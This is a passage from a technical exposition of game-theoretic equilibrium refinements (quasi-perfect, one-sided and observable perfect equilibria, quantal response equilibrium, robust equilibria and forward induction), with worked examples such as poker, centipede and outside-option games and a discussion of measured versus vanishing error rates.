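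A player who is sure to perform the task well should vote for themselves. If the opponent also votes for themselves and would fail with probability p, the task succeeds with probability 1 − p/2, because the opponent performs it only half the time. If the player votes for the opponent instead, it succeeds with probability 1 − p. If the opponent votes for the player, the task is certain to succeed whichever way the player votes. Voting for oneself and performing the task well is therefore the only admissible strategy.

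In an EFPE both players also take their own failures into account. Let Player 1 fail with probability p₁ and Player 2 with p₂, and let q be the probability that Player 2 votes for Player 1. Player 1's advantage from a self-vote is

(1 − q)(p₂ − p₁)/2 − q p₁.

Since slips make q positive, this advantage can be above zero only if p₁ is less than p₂. By the same reasoning, Player 2 votes for themselves only if p₂ is less than p₁. These conditions cannot both hold, so in every EFPE at least one player votes for the other, which is a weakly dominated strategy. In a QPE, each player treats their own failure rate as zero. The advantage becomes (1 − q)p₂/2 for Player 1, with a matching expression for Player 2, so both vote for themselves.

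Mertens concluded that QPE "seems in fact far superior to the original unqualified perfection itself" (quoted by Farina and Sandholm), because it keeps the backward reasoning of sequential equilibrium and also excludes weakly dominated strategies. In his paper's abstract, he says only that QPE may be superior. Farina and Sandholm report that researchers now agree with him.

The argument is less decisive if the players really do make mistakes. Suppose each would fail at the task one per cent of the time. If both vote for themselves, the task fails that often, but if both vote for each other, the outsider performs it and it never fails. Weak dominance compares plans assuming the player carries them out perfectly, so it cannot settle whether players should allow for their own mistakes. The voting game does show that EFPE requires the players to agree on who is more likely to make a mistake.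 QPE avoids this requirement only because each player ignores their own failure rate.

A strategy profile can be an EFPE without being a QPE, as in the game with one decision to hand over, or a QPE without being an EFPE. In the voting game, no profile is both. Pimienta and Shen nevertheless prove that QPE, like EFPE, selects the same strategies as sequential equilibrium for all but a negligible set of payoffs. The difference could still matter in poker and other zero-sum games. Because one player's payoffs must be the negatives of the other's, all zero-sum games together form a negligible set, and the theorem could fail for them.

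### Own slips as a tie-breaker

In the game with Out and In, QPE allows a player to choose In and plan to follow it with G, although Out gives the same payoff with no risk of slipping to B. Van Damme accepted this, but Blume and Meier object, asking why anyone should take that risk when mistakes are possible. They propose perfect quasi-perfect equilibrium, in which players consider their own future slips but treat them as infinitely less likely than the slips of others.

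The definition uses two sets of slip probabilities, η and ξ. At each information set, the player's choice must be a best response when the other players slip with probabilities η and the player slips at their own other information sets with probabilities ξ. The probabilities ξ go to zero first, with η held fixed, and then η goes to zero. Using the same probabilities for both and letting them go to zero together would give EFPE.

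A player's own slips then matter only when everything else is equal. In the game with Out and In, these slips make Out strictly better. In the game with one decision to hand over, Player 1 keeps the decision because Player 2's slips are the larger danger. Blume and Meier prove that every finite game with perfect recall has such an equilibrium and that every such equilibrium is a QPE. Its strategies are not weakly dominated in the normal form or in the agent form. QPE guarantees this only for the normal form, since it allows In, which is weakly dominated in the agent form.

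The order of the limits implies that each player regards their own slips as infinitely rarer than the other's, and these beliefs cannot both be right. The assumption is more natural when a reliable machine plays against a person, but even then only the machine's belief is accurate.

### When only one side makes mistakes

Farina and Sandholm assume this asymmetry in one-sided quasi-perfect equilibrium. One player, the machine, never makes mistakes, while the other, the imperfect player, may. For a given ε, the imperfect player's strategy must be an ε-quasi-perfect best response to the machine's, so it gives every action positive probability. The machine's strategy only has to be an ordinary best response to the imperfect player's. A one-sided quasi-perfect equilibrium is a limit of such strategy pairs as ε goes to zero.

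In a two-player zero-sum game with perfect recall, a one-sided quasi-perfect equilibrium always exists. For small ε, the machine maximises its expected payoff and the imperfect player minimises it, subject to Miltersen and Sørensen's minimum of εᵏ on each of the imperfect player's sequences. As with Selten's perturbed games, solutions exist and some sequence of them converges as ε goes to zero. Farina and Sandholm prove that the limit is a Nash equilibrium, so the machine keeps its guarantee of the game's value while preparing for the opponent's mistakes. A one-sided QPE is also faster to compute than an ordinary QPE.

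In the first game between Black and White, with White as the machine, Black's slips to b make r White's only best response. But quasi-perfect equilibrium does not protect the machine after its own mistakes. If the machine faces the choice between Out and In, it can choose Out and plan B after In, because it never expects to carry out that part of the plan. The plan would be poor if a software fault, or a mistake by the person entering the machine's moves, led to In.

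One-sided QPE also fails in general-sum games, because it allows threats that a player would not want to carry out. In Farina and Sandholm's example, Black chooses between a and b. If Black plays a, Black gets 0 and White gets 2. If Black plays b, White chooses between l, which gives both players −1, and r, which gives both 1. White would do better with r, so Black should play b and earn 1. But if White threatens to play l, Black prefers a, and White earns 2.

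Ordinary QPE and EFPE exclude this threat because Black plays b by accident with positive probability, so White strictly prefers r. If Black is the machine, it never slips to b, so White never has to carry out the threat and loses nothing by planning l. White may still slip to r, but b gives Black an average of −(1 − ε) + ε, which is below 0 for small ε. The threat therefore survives in a one-sided QPE, and Black earns 0 instead of 1. If White is the machine and Black can slip, the threat disappears. A machine that assumes its own play is perfect thus becomes vulnerable to empty threats. This cannot happen in zero-sum games, because no action hurts both players.

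### Counting only observed mistakes

Ganzfried (2022), in *Observable Perfect Equilibrium*, argues that all these concepts assume too many mistakes. They require an opponent to play every action with positive probability at every information set, including actions the player has seen no sign of. One unexpected bet is evidence of one mistake, so Ganzfried would assume that the opponent is otherwise as rational as possible.

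In the simplest case, Player 1 has private information, such as a hand of cards, and takes an action that Player 2 observes before replying. If Player 2 has seen action a, the only constraint in the perturbed game is that Player 1's probabilities of playing a, summed over all hands, total at least ε. Player 1 may choose which hands to play it with. An observable perfect equilibrium is a limit of Nash equilibria of these perturbed games, so the strategy depends on what Player 2 has seen. In longer games, Player 2 can recompute the strategy after each new observation. Ganzfried proves that an observable perfect equilibrium always exists in two-player zero-sum games with perfect recall.

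His test case is a small poker game. Each player puts 50 cents into the pot. Player 1 receives a winning or a losing hand with equal probability and can check, bet $1 or bet $2. Player 2 doesn't see the hand and can call a bet or fold. In equilibrium, Player 1 always bets $2 with a winning hand. With a losing hand, Player 1 bets $2 with probability 2/3 and otherwise checks. Player 2 calls a $2 bet with probability 1/3.

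A bet of $1 is always unexpected. Let α be the probability that Player 2 calls it. If Player 1 bets $1 instead of playing optimally, the cost is 2/3 − α dollars with a winning hand and 2α − 1 dollars with a losing hand. Player 1 has no reason to make this bet as long as neither cost is negative, so every α from 1/2 to 2/3 is compatible with Nash equilibrium. Ganzfried shows that EFPE, QPE, one-sided QPE and extensive-form proper equilibrium all allow this whole range. Player 2 is willing to call with any probability in this range if Player 1 mistakenly bets $1 twice as often with a winning hand as with a losing one, because the hand is then a winning one with probability 2/3 and Player 2 loses 50 cents on average whether calling or folding.

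Observable perfect equilibrium selects α = 5/9. If α were lower, betting $1 would cost Player 1 less with a losing hand than with a winning one. Player 1 would then make the required bets only with losing hands, so Player 2 should always call. If α were higher, Player 1 would make them only with winning hands, so Player 2 should always fold. At 5/9 the two costs are equal, and Player 2 gains 1/9 of a dollar from the mistake whichever hand Player 1 has. No other α in the range guarantees as much. At α = 1/2, Player 2 gains nothing if Player 1 has a losing hand.

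Myerson's original proper equilibrium, which ranks complete plans, also selects 5/9, so the example does not show that a new concept is necessary. Under its ranking, a $1 bet would almost certainly mean a losing hand if α were below 5/9 and a winning hand if α were above it. Extensive-form properness doesn't imply this because it ranks actions separately for each hand, without comparing mistakes made with a winning hand to mistakes made with a losing one. Ganzfried's concept gives the same answer here with only one constraint, and in zero-sum games one can compute its strategies in polynomial time.

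Whether calling with probability 5/9 is the best reply depends on why the opponent bet $1. Ganzfried considers an opponent who knows to check some weak hands but wrongly believes that $1 is the best bet. A natural reply is to play the equilibrium of the game in which only checking and betting $1 are possible, which means calling half the time. If the opponent instead knows about the $2 bet but not about checking, calling two thirds of the time would be justified. Ganzfried thinks people are more likely to make the first mistake. He recommends using any data a player has about the opponent, and 5/9 is meant for a player who has none.

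Ganzfried sees no reason why the concept should not work in general-sum games, but leaves this to future research. In the threat game, White would have to reply with r after observing b. But Black must decide before there is anything to observe, and at that point the definition adds no constraint that would discredit White's threat.

### When one player commits first

Threats work differently when a player can commit to them. In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a strategy, possibly a randomised one, and a follower then chooses a best response to it. Researchers use these games to model security problems, among others. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, no other commitment would give the leader a higher payoff, under some rule for how the follower breaks ties between best responses. But the leader's strategy can be poor in parts of the game tree that the follower reaches only by mistake.

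Marchesi and colleagues define quasi-perfect Stackelberg equilibrium to correct this. The follower must choose optimally at every information set while allowing for slips by the leader. The leader's commitment must also be optimal from each of the leader's information sets onwards, allowing for slips by the follower. Each side ignores its own future slips, as in a QPE. But when the leader considers a different commitment, the follower's best responses change too, even at decisions earlier in the tree.

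In the first game between Black and White, let White be the leader. Black plays a whether White commits to l or to r, so both are Stackelberg equilibria. Only r is quasi-perfect, because it earns White 5 instead of 0 when Black slips to b. In the threat game, White commits to the threat l, the opposite of its choice in the QPE, even though carrying it out after a slip by Black would hurt them both. When slips are rare, White earns close to 2 by committing to l, because Black then plays a, but only close to 1 by committing to r, because Black then plays b.

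## Mistakes at a measurable rate: what a vanishing error leaves out

The refinements described so far select strategies that are best when mistakes are rare enough. They don't specify how rare, because they take the error rate to zero while holding the payoffs fixed. In the game below, Row's best choice changes when Column's error rate passes about one per cent. Row's payoff comes first in each pair.

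| | Column plays L | Column plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays A | 1, 1 | −100, 0 |
| Row plays B | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

Column earns 1 from L and 0 from R whatever Row does, so Column should play L, and Row's best response is A. The pair (A, L) is the only Nash equilibrium, and it is strict, meaning that each player would lose by changing strategy alone. It passes every test based on vanishing trembles, including Okada's strict perfection, because A remains Row's only best response if Column's slips are rare enough.

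Suppose Column intends L but plays R by mistake with probability ε. Then A earns (1 − ε) × 1 − 100ε = 1 − 101ε on average, while B earns 0. A is better only if ε is below 1/101, just under one per cent. For example, A earns about 0.5 on average if Column errs 0.5 per cent of the time, but loses about 4 if Column errs 5 per cent of the time.

Row should therefore treat a careful Column and a careless one differently, but the refinements select A against both. If the −100 were −10,000, the threshold would fall to 1/10,001, and (A, L) would still pass every test. For any positive error rate, however small, there is a game like this one in which the refined equilibrium is bad advice. This is the main argument for measuring error rates instead of letting them go to zero.

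### How much mistakes can cost

A simple bound shows when the error rate matters. If the other players deviate from the equilibrium with total probability ε, their deviations lower a player's average payoff by at most ε(M − m), where M and m are the highest and lowest payoffs the player can get in the game. The bound follows from comparing two runs of the game, one with the deviations and one without, that use the same chance moves and the same random choices. The two runs are identical unless somebody deviates, and even then the player's payoffs in them differ by at most M − m.

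In the game above, the payoff range is 101 and Row loses exactly 101ε, so no smaller bound holds for all games. The bound holds for every Nash equilibrium, refined or not, and does not require deviations to be independent. It also covers a player's own slips if ε includes them. If all payoffs lie between 0 and 1, an error rate of one per cent lowers a player's expected payoff by at most 0.01, so treating the rate as zero does little harm. But if one outcome is disastrous, the expected loss from the same error rate can exceed the player's entire equilibrium payoff.

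One can also calculate a mistake rate up to which a strict equilibrium strategy remains optimal. Let δ be the amount by which it beats the next best strategy when nobody deviates, and let D be the most by which another strategy could beat it when somebody does. The equilibrium strategy remains optimal as long as (1 − ε)δ ≥ εD, which means ε ≤ δ/(δ + D). For Row, δ is 1 and D is 100, which gives 1/101 again.

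The ε in these formulas is the probability of an error anywhere in the game, which can be far higher than the error rate for a single decision. If each decision has a 0.1 per cent chance of error and errors are independent, the probability of at least one error in 1,000 decisions is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Suppose Column's L stands for a long task, and a single error anywhere in it has the same effect as R. With an error rate of 0.1 per cent per decision, A is already worse than B if the task takes ten decisions. For a task of 1,000 decisions, A is worthwhile only if the error rate per decision is below about one in 100,000.

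Independence matters here because one error is enough to cause the whole loss. If a shared fault caused all the errors, they would occur together, and most runs would contain none. If each error does separate damage, the average losses add up whether or not the errors are independent. The average loss from a thousand decisions, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of error, then equals the loss from one certain error.

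### What refinements still offer

Defenders of refinements can reply that these objections don't apply to the two-player zero-sum games for which many game-playing programs compute their strategies. An equilibrium strategy guarantees a player at least the value of such a game whatever the opponent's error rate, and refinement only adds gains from the opponent's mistakes. If Column's payoffs in the game above were the negatives of Row's, Column would want to answer A with R, and Row's equilibrium strategy would be B. But the guarantee assumes that the player carries out the strategy correctly, since a player's own mistakes can hurt it in zero-sum games too.

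Refinements are also useful in general-sum games. In the threat game, they rule out White's plan to play l, which would hurt both players, so Black can safely play b. But removing empty threats does not limit how much harm an honest mistake can do. The game between Row and Column has no threat to remove and no second equilibrium to choose.

In the first game between Black and White, White can plan r without measuring Black's error rate, because r is never worse than l. Row gains 1 from A if Column plays correctly and loses 100 if Column does not, so whether Row should play A depends on how often Column makes mistakes.

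A defender of equilibrium analysis could also answer that the game simply left out Column's mistakes. If Column slips two per cent of the time, the modeller can add a chance move that turns L into R with that probability, and B becomes Row's only equilibrium strategy. This is much like Selten's perturbed game, with ε fixed at two per cent instead of going to zero. But the modeller must then supply an error rate for every action at every information set, and a large game has far too many of them to measure one by one. (If Row had no estimate at all, B would at least have the better worst case.)

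### Quantal response equilibrium

McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, proposed a model that can derive all the error rates from the payoffs and a single number. In its most common version, a player chooses action a with probability

Pr(a) = exp(λπ(a)) / Σ exp(λπ(c)),

where the sum runs over all the player's actions c, and π(a) is the expected payoff of a against what the other players actually do, mistakes included. This is the logit formula. The number λ, called the precision, measures how strongly the player responds to payoffs. At λ = 0 all actions are equally likely, and as λ goes to infinity the player almost always chooses a best response. With two actions whose payoffs differ by d, the better one has probability 1/(1 + exp(−λd)).

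A quantal response equilibrium (QRE) assigns a probability to each action of each player such that, if the players calculate their expected payoffs from these probabilities and apply the formula, they get the same probabilities back. A QRE exists for every finite game and every λ. Selten's errors disappear in the limit, but the errors in a QRE remain, as Goeree, Holt and Palfrey emphasise in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2005).

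Like Myerson's proper equilibrium, QRE makes mistakes rarer the more they lose, but it does so gradually. In a logit QRE with payoffs in dollars and λ = 4, a mistake that loses one cent is only about four per cent more likely than one that loses two cents. In a proper equilibrium, it becomes infinitely more likely as the error rate goes to zero.

In the game between Row and Column, playing R lowers Column's payoff by 1 whatever Row does, so Column's equilibrium error rate is ε = 1/(1 + exp(λ)). Row's expected advantage from choosing A over B is then 1 − 101ε, so Row chooses A with probability 1/(1 + exp(−λ(1 − 101ε))).

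| Precision λ | Column's error rate | Average payoff of A | Probability that Row plays A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.8% | −0.82 | 3.7% |
| 6 | 0.25% | 0.75 | 98.9% |

A modest change in precision thus reverses Row's behaviour. The switch comes at λ = ln 100, or about 4.6, where Column's error rate is exactly 1/101 and Row chooses A half the time. These values of λ depend on the unit of payoff, since halving the unit would double every payoff and halve the λ that describes the same behaviour.

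Column's error rate depends only on how much Column loses by making the mistake, so Column would err just as often if Row's payoff of −100 became −10,000. Row therefore can't infer from high stakes that Column will be careful unless Column shares those stakes.

The table assumes that both players have the same precision, but the model doesn't require this. *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2018) describes versions in which precision differs between players, and in which players can be wrong about one another's precision. It reports some evidence that people underestimate how sophisticated others are. If Row were a machine that never slipped and knew Column's precision, it would play B when λ was below 4.6 and A when λ was above 4.6.

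### What happens as the errors disappear

As λ goes to infinity in this game, Column's error rate goes to zero and the QRE converges to (A, L). Taking this limit leads to the same advice as the refinements and loses the same information. McKelvey and Palfrey prove that the limits of logit QREs are Nash equilibria in any finite game, and show that the logit model selects one Nash equilibrium in almost all games.

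This limit need not be trembling-hand perfect. One example is the first game between Black and White, changed so that White chooses between l and r without learning what Black has done. White's expected gain from choosing r over l is then 5 times the probability of b, because the two replies give White different payoffs only after b. Black's payoff from b is at least 1 lower than from the other move, so the probability of b is at most 1/(1 + exp(λ)), which shrinks exponentially as λ grows. White's sensitivity to payoffs grows only in proportion to λ, so the effect of this gain on White's choice vanishes in the limit. White chooses r about 53 per cent of the time at λ = 1 and exactly half the time in the limit. But l is weakly dominated, so no trembling-hand perfect equilibrium includes it.

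In Selten's model, White also slips, but White's intended choice is an exact best response to even the slightest risk of b. In a QRE, the limited precision that makes Black slip also stops White from noticing small differences in payoffs.

If White sees that Black has played b before choosing, r is better by the full 5 rather than by 5 times a tiny probability. At λ = 1, White then chooses r 99.3 per cent of the time. This is an agent quantal response equilibrium, which McKelvey and Palfrey introduced for game trees in 1998. It applies the formula separately at each information set, using the expected payoffs from that point on. Because every action has positive probability, Bayes' rule determines beliefs everywhere in the tree. Goeree and colleagues explain that the limits of these equilibria are always sequential equilibria. These limits need not be trembling-hand perfect, since when White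 sees nothing, each player moves only once and White still chooses l half the time in the limit.

Whether this counts against QRE depends on whether it is used to advise players or to predict what they do. A player should not choose l, because r is at least as good in every case. But predicting that people choose each action half the time may be reasonable when the difference almost never matters. *Empirical Equilibrium* (2018) proposes a concept for prediction that keeps any Nash equilibrium that is a limit of behaviour in which players choose one action more often than another only if it is better. This does not automatically exclude weakly dominated strategies, and the paper cites earlier work in which players who update their strategies by simple, intuitive rules end up using them.

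Experience may not drive errors to zero. Compte (2023) argues that learning can become unstable when players respond too precisely to one another. Some noise may then be necessary for play to settle down, and play may settle away from the Nash equilibrium even if that equilibrium is unique and involves no randomising.

### How well it fits laboratory play

Goeree and colleagues compare QRE with Nash equilibrium in a range of experiments where people played for money against changing partners. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. In a Battle of the Sexes, each player received 6 for coordinating on their own favourite outcome and 2 for coordinating on the other's.

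Another example is a pricing experiment in which two sellers each chose a price between 60 and 160. The seller with the lower price sold one unit, and the other had to match that price and sold only a fraction of a unit. Each seller gains by slightly undercutting the other, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to charge 60, however large the fraction.

| Experiment | Nash equilibrium | QRE | Observed |
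|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperation rate | 0% | about 22% | 20–25% |
| Battle of the Sexes: rate of giving way | 25% | about 40% | 37% |
| Average price when the dearer seller sells 0.2 units | 60 | 78 | 69 |
| Average price when the dearer seller sells 0.8 units | 60 | 128 | 121 |

The prices are the most impressive case because the researchers took the precision from an earlier experiment with a different game. Mistakes here also move the average choice away from the Nash equilibrium, rather than just scattering choices around it. If one seller sometimes charges too much, the other loses less by charging a high price too, so each seller's errors make the other more likely to overcharge. When the higher-priced seller still sells 0.8 units, this feedback raises the average price to twice the Nash prediction.

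In the centipede game, a measured error rate can reverse the conclusion of backward reasoning. Two players alternate turns. On each turn, a player either takes the larger of two amounts of money, which ends the game, or passes, which doubles both amounts and lets the other player choose next. In the four-move version, Player 1 can take 40 cents at the first move, leaving 10 for Player 2. At the third move, Player 1 can take 160. If Player 1 passes, Player 2 can either take 320 and leave Player 1 with 80, or pass, which gives Player 1 640 and Player 2 160.

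Player 2 should take at the last move, so Player 1 should take at the third, and by the same reasoning Player 1 should take at the first. But if Player 2 passes at the last move with probability p, passing at the third move earns Player 1 an average of 80 + 560p, which is more than the 160 from taking if p exceeds 1/7, or about 14 per cent. McKelvey and Palfrey found in 1992 that people passed at the last move 25 per cent of the time, so a Player 1 who knew this should have passed at the third.

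In their experiment, players took the money 7 per cent of the time at the first move, then 38, 64 and 75 per cent at the next three. Nash equilibrium requires Player 1 to always take at the first move. A QRE that uses the same precision for this game and a six-move version gives 16, 27, 37 and 69 per cent. It reproduces the rise but greatly underestimates how often people take at the third move.

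Mistakes can also be helpful. Suppose each member of a group gets a benefit worth 0.8 if at least one of them volunteers at a cost of 0.2. In the symmetric Nash equilibrium, the chance that nobody volunteers rises from 12.5 per cent in a group of three to 22 per cent in a group of twelve, because each member relies more on the others. Goeree and colleagues report an experiment in which that chance fell steadily over the same range. QRE predicts this decline for large groups. Volunteering never costs a player more than 0.2, so at a fixed precision each member volunteers at least about 10 per cent of the time, and in a large enough group somebody almost certainly volunteers.

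QRE does not always fit observed play better than Nash equilibrium does. *Stability of Mixed-Strategy-Based Iterative Logit Quantal Response Dynamics in Game Theory* (2013) considers only the QREs that are stable when players repeatedly adjust to one another by the logit formula. In two of the ten laboratory games it examines, average play was closer to the Nash equilibrium than to the stable QRE.

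QRE also assumes that players correctly anticipate how often the others make mistakes, which requires experience. In the pricing experiment with 0.2 units, the average price was 88 in the first round and fell as sellers learned that others were undercutting them. For situations that people face only once, Goeree and colleagues recommend models of how players reason about each other that do not assume equilibrium.

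Researchers cannot tell from a good fit why people deviate. Someone who passes at the last move of the centipede game may have slipped or may want the other player to have the money. *A Statistical Theory of Equilibrium in Games* (1996) shows that QRE is equivalent to a game in which players choose perfectly but have payoffs that include random terms. The estimated error rate therefore combines slips with any motives the stated payoffs leave out. Row can use this rate to choose between A and B, since Row's payoff depends only on how often Column plays R. But the rate would be a poor guide to how Column's behaviour would change with more training or better equipment.

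### Can the model fit anything?

A researcher who can choose λ after seeing the data can fit them more easily than one who must use Nash equilibrium. In a prisoner's dilemma, the researcher can match any cooperation rate between zero and one half by choosing λ, so a good fit is weak evidence. *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2007) raised a more fundamental objection, about the random errors behind the formula.

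The logit formula follows if players misperceive the payoff of each action by a random amount and choose the action that looks best. These errors must be independent and follow the same bell-like distribution, called the extreme value distribution. Haile and colleagues prove that if the errors can have different distributions, QRE can explain any behaviour in any finite normal-form game, as long as every action has positive probability. This holds even if the errors average zero and are independent across actions.

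Suppose Column plays R 90 per cent of the time, although L always pays 1 more. This could happen if Column perceives L's payoff correctly but overestimates R's by 2 with probability 0.9 and underestimates it by 18 with probability 0.1. These errors average zero, but they make R look better than L 90 per cent of the time.

Goeree and colleagues reply that nearly all applications assume independent errors with the same distribution for every action. Under that assumption, a player can never choose the worse of two actions more often than the better one, so Column's behaviour in this example would refute the model. The logit version with a single λ is even more restrictive. Haile and colleagues accept that the usual assumptions have testable consequences. They conclude that a good fit in a single game is only as informative as those assumptions are restrictive, and they recommend testing whether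 the model predicts how behaviour changes between related games.

The results of such tests are mixed. The pricing experiment counts as a success because its precision came from elsewhere. But Haile and colleagues cite a study by McKelvey, Palfrey and Roberto Weber in which the logit model failed to fit a set of asymmetric two-by-two games when both players were assigned the same precision. In another study of asymmetric matching pennies, the model fitted the data only after the researchers allowed for risk aversion.

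The choice of formula also affects predictions about high stakes. Under the logit formula, multiplying all payoffs by 100 has the same effect as multiplying the precision by 100, so serious mistakes should almost disappear when the stakes are large. In the centipede game the stakes double at every move, yet people still passed at the last move a quarter of the time. Goeree and colleagues therefore used a different rule for the centipede estimates above. Under their rule only the ratio between payoffs matters, so multiplying all payoffs by the same amount does not reduce mistakes. Depending on the rule, an error rate measured in a low-stakes test could be far too high or about right for a high-stakes decision.

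Goeree and colleagues also do not expect a precision estimated in one experiment to hold for different people and payment schemes. It may transfer even less well to language models. Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, found that these models follow human rules of thumb more rigidly than people do. The case for measurement is therefore strongest where someone can observe the same players making the same kind of decision many times.

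### Perturbed payoffs and noisy learning

A modeller can also assume that the payoffs, rather than the players' choices, are slightly wrong. In *Robust Equilibria in Continuous Games*, Lotidis, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2025) study which equilibria survive every small change to the payoffs, and whether players who learn from noisy feedback will reach them. In a continuous game, players choose from a continuous range, such as all prices or all probabilities, and payoffs vary smoothly with their choices.

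Whether an equilibrium survives a small change in payoffs depends on how "small" is defined. Suppose a single player chooses x between 0 and 1 and earns x, so the best choice is 1. Now subtract η exp(2(x − 1)/η) from the payoff, for some tiny positive η. This never changes the payoff by more than η. But at x = 1 the subtracted term has a slope of 2, while x has a slope of only 1, so the payoff is falling there and the best choice is now slightly below 1. Lotidis and colleagues prove that an arbitrarily small change in payoffs can destroy any equilibrium of any continuous game.

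They therefore compare the slopes of the payoffs, meaning how fast each player's payoff changes as that player's own choice changes. An equilibrium is strategically robust if it remains an equilibrium in every game whose slopes are close enough to the original ones. The choice x = 1 passes this test in the original problem, because the slope there is 1 and no change smaller than 1 can reverse it. If the payoff were −(x − 1/2)², the best choice would be 1/2, where the slope is zero, and the slightest tilt would move it. In general, an equilibrium is robust exactly when every move away from it initially lowers payoffs at some minimum positive rate. This can happen only at corners of the set of possible choices. (For games with irregular payoffs, the theory covers local equilibria, at which no small change of strategy helps.)

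The players follow a learning rule called "follow the regularised leader". After each round, they add the slope they observed to a running total. They then choose the strategy that does best against this total after subtracting a penalty, the regulariser, that keeps strategies from changing abruptly. One common penalty gives the logit formula again, with running totals in place of expected payoffs. Near a robust equilibrium, all the slopes point towards it, so the totals grow steadily in that direction while random noise tends to average out. If the players start close enough and adjust in small enough steps, they converge to the equilibrium with a probability as close to one as desired. This holds for every regulariser, even if players see only their own payoffs and have to estimate the slopes by experimenting.

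Other equilibria lack this protection. If every player's equilibrium choice lies in the interior of the range, as in matching pennies, and the slopes are persistently noisy, the players' strategies converge to the equilibrium with probability zero. Yet such an equilibrium passes Selten's test, because it is fully mixed. Lotidis and colleagues also construct a one-player problem whose best choice lies at the edge of the range but has a slope of zero. The player always converges to that choice with one regulariser and never does with another.

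Strict equilibria of finite games, including (A, L), are robust. Let x be the probability that Row plays A and y the probability that Column plays L. Row's payoff is x(101y − 100), which has slope 1 in x when y = 1, and Column's payoff is y, which has slope 1 in y. Players who start near (A, L) and receive noisy feedback will therefore probably learn to play it.

Mistakes in play, however, differ from noise in the feedback, because averaging does not remove their effect. If Column intends L but slips at rate ε, Row's slope falls from 1 to 1 − 101ε. A robust equilibrium tolerates some change in the slopes, but how much depends on the game, and here the limit is again a slip rate of 1/101. If Column slips two per cent of the time, Row's slope is −1.02, and the same learning rule leads Row from A to B.

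## Deviations as deliberate signals: forward induction

An error rate, measured or vanishing, describes unintended moves. But a player may leave the expected path for a reason, and the other players may be able to work it out. Forward induction treats an unexpected move as a rational choice that reveals what the player plans to do next. Hillas and Kohlberg contrast it with backward induction, in which players who see something unexpected still assume that the others will choose rationally in the future. In forward induction, they assume that the others chose rationally in the past.

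### The outside-option game

The standard example adds an outside option to the Battle of the Sexes. Player 1 can stay out, which gives each player a payoff of 2, or enter. If Player 1 enters, both players choose between the opera and the football without seeing each other's choice. Player 1's payoff comes first in each pair.

| Player 1's plan | Player 2 goes to the opera | Player 2 goes to the football |
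|---|---|---|
| Stay out | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Enter, then opera | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Enter, then football | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

In one Nash equilibrium, Player 1 stays out because Player 2 would go to the football. This equilibrium passes the refinements in which the probability of mistakes shrinks to zero. If Player 2 goes to the football, Player 1 earns 0 by entering for the opera and 1 by entering for the football, so entering for the opera is the worse mistake. Proper equilibrium assumes that worse mistakes are much rarer, so if Player 1 enters by mistake, Player 2 should infer that Player 1 chose the football, and going there is Player 2's best response. The equilibrium is therefore proper, which also makes it trembling-hand perfect and, however the game tree is drawn, quasi-perfect.

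Forward induction rejects the equilibrium in which Player 1 stays out. Player 1 can get 2 for certain by staying out, and entering for the football never earns more than 1, so entering makes sense only if Player 1 is aiming for the 3 at the opera. Player 2 should therefore expect Player 1 at the opera and go there too, and a Player 1 who foresees this should enter.

In *On Forward Induction*, Govindan and Wilson (2009) turn this reasoning into a general definition. For a given outcome, such as staying out, they call a strategy relevant if it is an optimal reply in at least one equilibrium with that outcome. (Their equilibria are weakly sequential, a version of sequential equilibrium in which a player's strategy need not be optimal at information sets that the strategy itself rules out.) The outcome satisfies forward induction if it can arise when players who see a deviation attribute it only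 to relevant strategies, wherever these could explain it. Staying out is an equilibrium as long as Player 2 goes to the opera with probability at most 2/3. At exactly 2/3, entering for the opera also earns 2, so that plan is relevant, while entering for the football is never optimal. If Player 1 enters, Player 2 must therefore believe that Player 1 is going to the opera, so staying out fails the test.

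### Strategic stability

Kohlberg and Mertens (1986), in *On the Strategic Stability of Equilibria*, reached the same conclusion without assuming anything about how players interpret a deviation. They asked which equilibria are self-enforcing and listed three conditions that seemed necessary: backward induction, iterated dominance and invariance. Iterated dominance requires the solution to survive the removal of strategies no sensible player would use. Invariance requires that the solution not depend on how one draws the game tree or on redundant strategies.

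They define a stable set as a minimal closed set of equilibria such that every slightly perturbed game has an equilibrium close to the set. This condition covers every pattern of small mistakes, including those that nobody considers likely.

Staying out fails under one such pattern. Suppose that Player 1 slips into "enter, then opera" ten times as often as into "enter, then football". Player 1 never chooses the second plan on purpose, so after entering, Player 1 is at least ten times as likely to go to the opera as to the football. Player 2 then does better by choosing the opera, which makes entering worth almost 3 to Player 1, so Player 1 enters. The equilibrium in which both go to the opera is strict, so no such pattern breaks it, and it forms a stable set by itself.

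Other games need solution sets with more than one member. Suppose Player 1 has a strategy that is always better than two others, M and B, and Player 2's choice between L and R matters only if Player 1 plays M or B. L is better against M, and R is better against B. If we delete B as dominated, R becomes weakly dominated, so only L is admissible. If we delete M instead, only R is admissible. A theory consistent with both deletions therefore cannot select a single strategy for Player 2.

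Kohlberg and Mertens regarded their definition as a first attempt, since some of their stable sets do not contain the backward induction outcome. Mertens later fixed this with a stricter definition based on topology. In *Lexicographic Numbers in Extensive Form Games*, Dilmé (2022) offers a version easier to check. He writes the likelihood of each slip as a number times a power of an infinitesimal ε, and calls an outcome stable if every assignment of such likelihoods has an equilibrium with that outcome. If Player 1 chooses among all three plans at once, a likelihood of ε for the opera and ε² for the football is enough to eliminate staying out. Every game has at least one stable outcome in this sense.

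### From backward to forward induction

Hillas and Kohlberg use a game of the same form to show that forward induction also follows from backward induction plus invariance, without any argument about intentions. In the game above, their approach gives Player 1 a third option after entering, a lottery that ends the game with the staying-out payoffs with probability 3/4 and otherwise sends Player 1 to the opera. Player 1 could already randomise in this way, so the lottery is redundant, and by invariance adding it should change nothing.

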